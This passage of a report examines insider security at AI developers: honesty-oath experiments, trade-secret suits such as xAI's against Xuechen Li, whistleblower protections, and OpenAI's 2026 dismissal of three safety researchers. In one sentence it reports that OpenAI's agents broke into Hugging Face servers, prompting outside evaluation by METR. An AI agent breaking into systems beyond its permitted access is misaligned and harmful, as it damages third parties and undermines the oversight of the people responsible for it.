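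Kristal and colleagues also published the original data from the insurance experiment. They reported that, before the experiment started, customers assigned to sign at the bottom had already driven their cars about 15,000 miles more than customers in the other group, and they suspected that the random assignment had failed. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, published evidence of fabrication, most of which a group of anonymous researchers had uncovered. Customers in the data were equally likely to have driven any distance up to 50,000 miles, and none had driven further. Thousands of people had supposedly written down their mileage by hand without favouring round numbers. Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data but could not tell from the file who had done it. The journal retracted the original paper the same year.

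In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), the bloggers Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson alleged that a different person had tampered with the data from the first laboratory experiment by moving participants between groups in a spreadsheet. They wrote that Francesca Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing those data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). She denies any academic misconduct (Byrne, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025).

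The replication compared two positions for a signature, so it does not show that signatures do nothing. Kristal and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about signing versus not signing. Experiments on oaths are more relevant to a company deciding whether to have staff sign a security policy at all.

### Honesty oaths and their wording

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such experiment, with 21,506 online participants in the UK and the US. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their earnings and paid a 35% "tax", which went to the Red Cross. Those who reported less kept more. Most participants first saw one of 21 oaths, which they could accept by ticking a box or retyping the text, while a control group saw none. The main measure was tax compliance, calculated as reported income divided by actual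 income.

Average compliance was 82.3% without an oath and 86.2% with one. This is a small effect, with a *d* of 0.09. Ten of the 21 oaths made a statistically significant difference compared with no oath, and the results depended on the wording, as this selection shows:

| Oath | Tax compliance | Participants who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Promise to earn fellow citizens' trust by being honest | 82.7% | 28.8% |
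| Statement that the participant is an honest person | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| Basic promise to give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Basic promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Promise to report income from the sorting task honestly | 89.7% | 18.5% |

The most successful oath named exactly what participants had to do. It raised compliance by 7.4 points in the raw averages and 8.5 in the statistical model, and nearly halved the tax lost. Oaths about character, trust or empathy had little effect. However, after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for making many comparisons, none of the oaths was significantly better than the basic promise, so the evidence for specific wording is promising but not conclusive. They published the final version in January 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*.

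The researchers who designed the experiment were specialists in dishonesty, but they predicted the ranking of the oaths hardly better than chance. None of the groups asked, including finance professionals and members of the public, identified the best oath. Companies should therefore be wary when an expert is confident that a particular policy text will change behaviour.

Smaller experiments also suggest a modest and unreliable benefit. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a series of studies with an overall *d* of −0.13, though the oath increased dishonesty in one of them. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath reduced the share of dishonest messages in a game from 56% to 41%, a large drop, but chance could plausibly explain it. A meta-analysis cited by Zickfeld and colleagues combined 124 results and found an average *d* of 0.27, which fell to as little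 as 0.14 after correction for journals' tendency to publish positive findings.

Timing makes these results hard to apply to a policy signed once a year. Compliance was 87.4% when people took the oath just before reporting their income and 85.0% when they took it only minutes earlier, before the sorting task. Zickfeld and colleagues did not test how long an oath's effect lasts, but if a few minutes weaken it, a policy signed in January may have little influence by November.

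Sebastian Hafenbrädl, one of the researchers, advises employers to spell out the behaviour they want instead of using general pledges, according to IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025). The school also recommends placing the oath close to the act. An AI developer that grants just-in-time access could do both by adding a sentence to the request form, such as "I will not copy these weights outside this cluster." Retyping the text worked better than ticking a box for some oaths, including the most successful, but staff who make several requests a day would soon resent the retyping.

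### Surveys of compliance

Other researchers ask employees why they follow security policies. *Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) combined 25 quantitative studies of policy compliance. It sorted 105 possible influences into 17 categories and measured how closely each category was associated with compliance. Employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs were important, while rewards and punishments had a relatively weak link to compliance.

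If that is right, a policy that explains why model weights matter might achieve more than one that lists penalties. But much of this research relies on questionnaires in which employees describe their own behaviour or intentions. Someone who has just ticked "security is important to me" will probably tick "I intend to follow the policy" a page later, if only to appear consistent. The two answers will then correlate even if neither predicts what people do at work. Employees may also doubt that a survey is anonymous, and anyone planning a theft has good reason to lie.

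People's intentions predict their mistakes particularly poorly. More than half the people at UC San Diego Health fell for a phishing email, though hardly any of them can have meant to. Hundreds of employees avoided seven simulated emails in a row and clicked on the eighth. Lain and Jost similarly describe phishing as a problem of attention more than knowledge, even for the most susceptible employees.

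Cram and colleagues found higher compliance with general security policies than with specific ones, such as rules on anti-virus software, whereas the most successful oath in the oath experiment was the most specific. Self-reporting might also explain this apparent conflict, since it is easier for people to tell a researcher that they follow "the security policy" than that they have never postponed an update. The oath result deserves more weight because it is based on observed behaviour, which is better evidence here, even though it comes from a game.

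### Applying the results to AI developers

The phishing trials measured employees' mistakes, so they help show how an outsider might get an employee's password, one of the routes that RAND's experts considered most likely to succeed. Stealing weights is a deliberate act, and the trials provide almost no evidence about whether a course would have stopped a deliberate thief such as Linwei Ding. None of them measured careless disclosure.

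The oath experiments do concern deliberate dishonesty, but participants earned an average bonus of only 49 pence, so hiding all of their income would typically have saved them less than 20 pence. An engineer who takes a training pipeline to a competitor might gain a senior job or a start-up, and risks prison. A promise that works when only pennies are at stake could easily fail when the rewards are larger. But the threat of prosecution may make a reminder more effective than it was in an anonymous game with no punishment.

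None of these experiments tested staff with access to model weights. The participants were hospital staff, employees of a large service company, students and online workers. AI engineers may be better than average at spotting a crude phishing email. Lain and colleagues found that people with weaker computer skills were more susceptible, as were those who used one specialised program for repetitive work. But someone trying to steal an unreleased model would presumably write a more convincing email than the hospital's security team did.

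A single AI developer would struggle to run a large enough trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in clicks from 13.8% to 12.0% with one email, it would need about 5,400 people in each group, though repeated emails would reduce that number. Measuring the effect on theft would not be feasible. If one employee in 1,000 stole secrets each year and training halved the rate, a one-year trial would need about 47,000 people per group, even if the company detected every theft. A developer could more realistically test smaller steps, for example by randomly varying the wording of its access requests and counting how many people copy files to a forbidden location.

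Defenders of policy acknowledgments can reply that deterring thieves was never the main purpose. Many people who break a rule do not know it exists, and an acknowledgment may work by telling them. For example, leavers may not realise that what they know is proprietary, or that they are no longer allowed to log in to look up their own employment records. Zickfeld and colleagues' results give this reply some support, since the two most successful oaths made clear what participants had to do or what was forbidden.

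The reply works only if people take in the rule, and the hospital's ten-second sessions are a reason to doubt that they do. Most people who are honestly unaware of the rules will still be unaware after clicking a button at the end of a 30-page policy, although the signature may help the employer in court. A departing researcher would be more likely to take in three sentences stating which files to return, which accounts not to use and which methods remain secret. An employer could check by asking the researcher to explain the rules and comparing the answers with those of leavers who had received only the long policy.

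## What a signed policy does in court, and what it may not forbid

A signed security policy can affect what an employer can prove later, even though it may do little to change what a researcher does. AI companies increasingly need that proof. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are turning to trade-secret suits against competitors and former employees because other kinds of intellectual property protect AI technology poorly.

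### Reasonable measures to keep a secret

The main US statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under it, an owner must show that it had a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened harm, according to Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed Apple's suit against OpenAI. Information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is valuable because others don't know it and the owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. A developer that took no such measures loses the claim, even if nobody disputes that a former engineer copied the files.

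The Act doesn't list the measures, so companies describe whatever they do. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li cites security training for all employees, background checks, a written security policy and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Staff who handle sensitive data must also pass through an assessment showing that they understood their training, which is better evidence than clicking an acknowledgment button. In a separate suit against OpenAI, xAI said it also limits access to the code of its Grok models to a small group and monitors unusual downloads, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*.

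A signed confidentiality agreement shows that the owner took care and that the person who signed it had a duty of secrecy. Under the Act, breaching such a duty is an improper way to obtain a secret. The agreement also lets the employer sue for breach of contract, which doesn't require proof that the information was a trade secret.

Prompt revocation counts towards the same test, because a company that leaves former staff with working logins will find it harder to argue that it kept its files secret. Apple cites its offboarding procedures as a secrecy measure, alongside its agreements, training and access controls, so OpenAI has a legal reason to call those procedures careless. Matthew Kohel, a lawyer quoted in *Apple’s trade secret attack on OpenAI* (Biermann, 2026), thinks Apple failed by not recovering Chang Liu's laptop and by leaving open a flaw that let him reach Apple's storage for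 weeks. He still considers Apple's evidence strong. Both views can be right because the law requires reasonable measures, not perfect ones. One missing laptop and an unknown bug probably won't defeat Apple's claim, but proof that Apple routinely leaves access open might.

The court has not yet ruled on that point, and xAI's suit against OpenAI depended on OpenAI's conduct, not on xAI's security. This report therefore bases the link between slow offboarding and losing a case on the wording of the test and on lawyers' advice. Lowenstein Sandler recommends that companies end access promptly, recover devices, preserve records and investigate unusual downloads. It also suggests keeping a record of these steps, which would show a court that the company followed its own policy. If a company promises to close accounts within an hour but usually takes a week, the other side can use that gap as evidence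 against it.

### What Xuechen Li signed

Li joined xAI on 26 February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and signed a confidentiality agreement that day. He promised to keep xAI's information secret during and after his employment. He also agreed that when he left, he would return all of it, delete any copies on his own devices and let xAI check that he had done so.

According to xAI, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million for shares he had sold. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before copying them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, after accepting a job at OpenAI. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had searched for xAI's documents and returned them.

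xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software that detects such transfers. It says that Li, with his lawyer present, admitted taking the files and covering his tracks, and gave it a handwritten statement. On 18 August he signed an authorisation for xAI to examine his accounts and devices. The passwords he supplied did not include the one for the most important account, which he had changed a week earlier. His lawyer said Li didn't remember it.

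Three of xAI's five claims depend directly on Li's signatures: breach of the agreement, breach of the exit certificate, and fraud in signing that certificate. In the fraud claim, xAI says it trusted the certificate and so let Li leave without further investigation. That may help xAI in court, but it also shows the risk of relying on an exit certificate without checking it. If xAI had used the time between Li's resignation and his last day to review his recent transfers, it might have found the copying while he still worked there.

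On 2 September 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI a temporary restraining order. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and online accounts for examination and to list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information. It also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of that information.

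In the order, Lin used the definition of confidential information from the agreement Li had signed, and forbade Li to violate either that agreement or the signed exit certificate. This is striking in California, where, as Biermann notes, an employer can't enforce a contract that bans staff from joining a competitor. But the order was temporary, and due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless the court or the parties extended it.

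At the hearing, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue an order but worried that parts of it could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Judge Lin gave Li a day to identify the parts he refused to follow for that reason. A signed promise to hand over passwords may therefore be hardest to enforce against the people most likely to have stolen something.

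Li never became an OpenAI employee, according to OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025). Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 and dismissed the amended version in June. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). In February she had written that xAI "may state misappropriation claims" against a couple of former employees, according to heise online's *No plausible claim*. This wording leaves room for the separate case against Li but is not a finding that he is liable, and there appears to have been no judgment on the merits.

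### What a new employer asks recruits to sign

A new employer can ask recruits to certify that they have brought nothing from their last job. After Apple sued OpenAI, Lowenstein Sandler advised companies to have hires from competitors confirm that they have returned their old employer's property and will not use or disclose its secrets. A company that hires several people from one competitor should consider extra training and certificates, and ways to keep sensitive information separate. Biermann adds that the company can limit the overlap between a recruit's new work and their old projects.

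Such a certificate is evidence of what the new employer knew. Patricia Dyck, another lawyer Biermann interviewed, thinks OpenAI's best defence would be that it was unaware of any wrongdoing by its employees. To argue that, OpenAI would need to show it had clearly told recruits not to use a former employer's information. But Apple alleges that OpenAI asked candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews. If Apple can prove this, a form forbidding it would do very little to help OpenAI's defence.

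Even without a certificate, a new employer is not automatically liable for what a recruit has kept. Judge Lin described one of xAI's arguments as "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession", according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that she also treated questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring.

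The certificate may be more useful as a reminder. xAI alleged that a second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, copied source code but deleted it from his personal device during garden leave, the period when a departing employee is still on the payroll but no longer working. OpenAI argued that he therefore couldn't have used the code after joining. A form sent weeks before the start date could prompt an honest recruit to find forgotten files before joining. The recruit would be safer telling the old employer before deleting anything, since deletion can look like destroying evidence. A dishonest recruit could still sign a false certificate for the new employer, just as they could for the old one.

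Both employers' forms should also cover AI agents, because a departing employee could truthfully certify that they had returned every file and forget an agent that can still read them. In July 2026, a federal magistrate judge in California found that a former Capconvert employee and his new company had violated a restraining order by continuing to run AI agents. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the agents either had been developed with Capconvert's information or still had access to it.

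### Disclosures that the law protects

The agreement Li signed covers trade secrets, know-how and "any other non-public information" that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Taken literally, this wording could cover a failed safety test, or the fact that a former contractor's key still gives access to the stored model weights. Several laws limit how far an employer can enforce it.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court filing made under seal. Employers must give notice of this immunity in any confidentiality contract with an employee, contractor or consultant, or refer in the contract to a policy that explains it. An employer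 that gives no notice can still sue, but can't recover legal fees or exemplary damages (extra damages for wilful and malicious conduct) under the Act. xAI is seeking both from Li, so if it wins, what it can recover could depend on whether it gave this notice.

This immunity doesn't cover reports of a training run that is dangerous but legal, and it doesn't by itself stop an employer from firing the person who reports. It also doesn't excuse unauthorised access, so a former employee who uses an old login to gather evidence could still be liable for logging in.

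California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further for some staff at developers of the most advanced models. A developer may not use a policy or contract to stop them from reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. Developers must also tell these employees their rights, and can do so with a yearly written notice that each employee acknowledges.

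The two laws protect reports to different people:

| Who receives the report | Defend Trade Secrets Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A manager, or a colleague responsible for fixing the problem | Not listed | Protected |
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Protected if made in confidence about a suspected violation of law | Protected |
| A lawyer | Protected on the same terms | Not listed |
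| An outside evaluator of AI models | Not listed | Not listed |
| A journalist or the public | Not listed | Not listed |

SB 53's special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors and most other staff have to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's legislature dropped a whistleblower section from the RAISE Act before passing it in 2025.

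The EU has broader rules. Since August 2026 its general whistleblower directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former workers as well as current employees. In some circumstances it also protects people who go public, for example if they reported to an authority that then failed to act in time. But the directive applies to violations of law, so a danger that the AI Act doesn't address may not be covered.

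### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They were not allowed to reveal that the promise existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned over safety concerns, said he had refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

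Chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement promise, unless it was mutual. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged staff from reporting to regulators. OpenAI said its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

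Unlike a confidentiality agreement, a non-disparagement promise can forbid criticism that reveals no secret. It therefore adds almost nothing to a company's reasonable measures to protect its secrets. OpenAI could drop the promise without weakening its protection of model weights or algorithmic insights.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for violating its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, cites a Bloomberg report that they had allegedly given company details to an outside group that tests AI models. Bloomberg's unnamed source said some of the details concerned how OpenAI's systems are built.

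OpenAI says its investigation found a pattern of misconduct but hasn't published the specific violations. It maintains that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own account a week later in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, an AI development site. He says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. The three reply that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni, who was working with other companies on commitments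 to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three deny leaking to the press.

Wang's case is about residual access. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that, according to Wang, OpenAI said it fired her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove her access, but they didn't. The executive's messages kept appearing among her own, and she couldn't disconnect the inbox herself. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

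If this is accurate, OpenAI dismissed someone partly over access that it had failed to revoke after she asked. OpenAI may have evidence that contradicts her, and her request to IT should have left a record that could settle much of the matter. The company evidently could end access quickly when it wanted to, because Korbak says a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building after he was told.

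### Confidentiality and safety reports

The three researchers argue that dismissals like theirs make colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside evaluators. In late October, twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over alleged leaks, and he later said he was fired for sharing a safety document with outside researchers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

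None of this measures how many people have stayed silent. The main witnesses are people OpenAI fired, and they have an interest in how the public sees their dismissal. Their argument is still plausible, because an employee who isn't sure whether a conversation with METR is allowed may lose their job if they have it and loses nothing if they don't. Such an employee will avoid more permitted conversations when the rule is less clear.

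There is also a serious case for strict rules, because know-how could easily leak through an evaluator that works with several companies. Even well-meaning researchers will sometimes make mistakes if each decides alone what to share. Korbak and colleagues, who don't dispute the need for rules, ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

Clear rules with a protected reporting channel seem better for both secrecy and safety than broad rules that managers interpret afterwards. But a channel is not enough, because it suits employees who have already found a danger, and much of an evaluator's work is asking ordinary questions before anyone knows whether there is one. Neither the Defend Trade Secrets Act nor SB 53 lists evaluators among the people staff can safely talk to, so a company's policy would have to specify who the evaluators are, what staff may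 tell them and who decides in doubtful cases.

This will matter more if OpenAI gives independent evaluators continuing access similar to employees', as Altman promised in September 2026, according to the researchers' letter. The evaluators would then need their own onboarding, confidentiality terms and offboarding. With written rules for those contacts, OpenAI could also tell a dismissed employee, and perhaps the public, which rule the employee had broken without revealing the secret.
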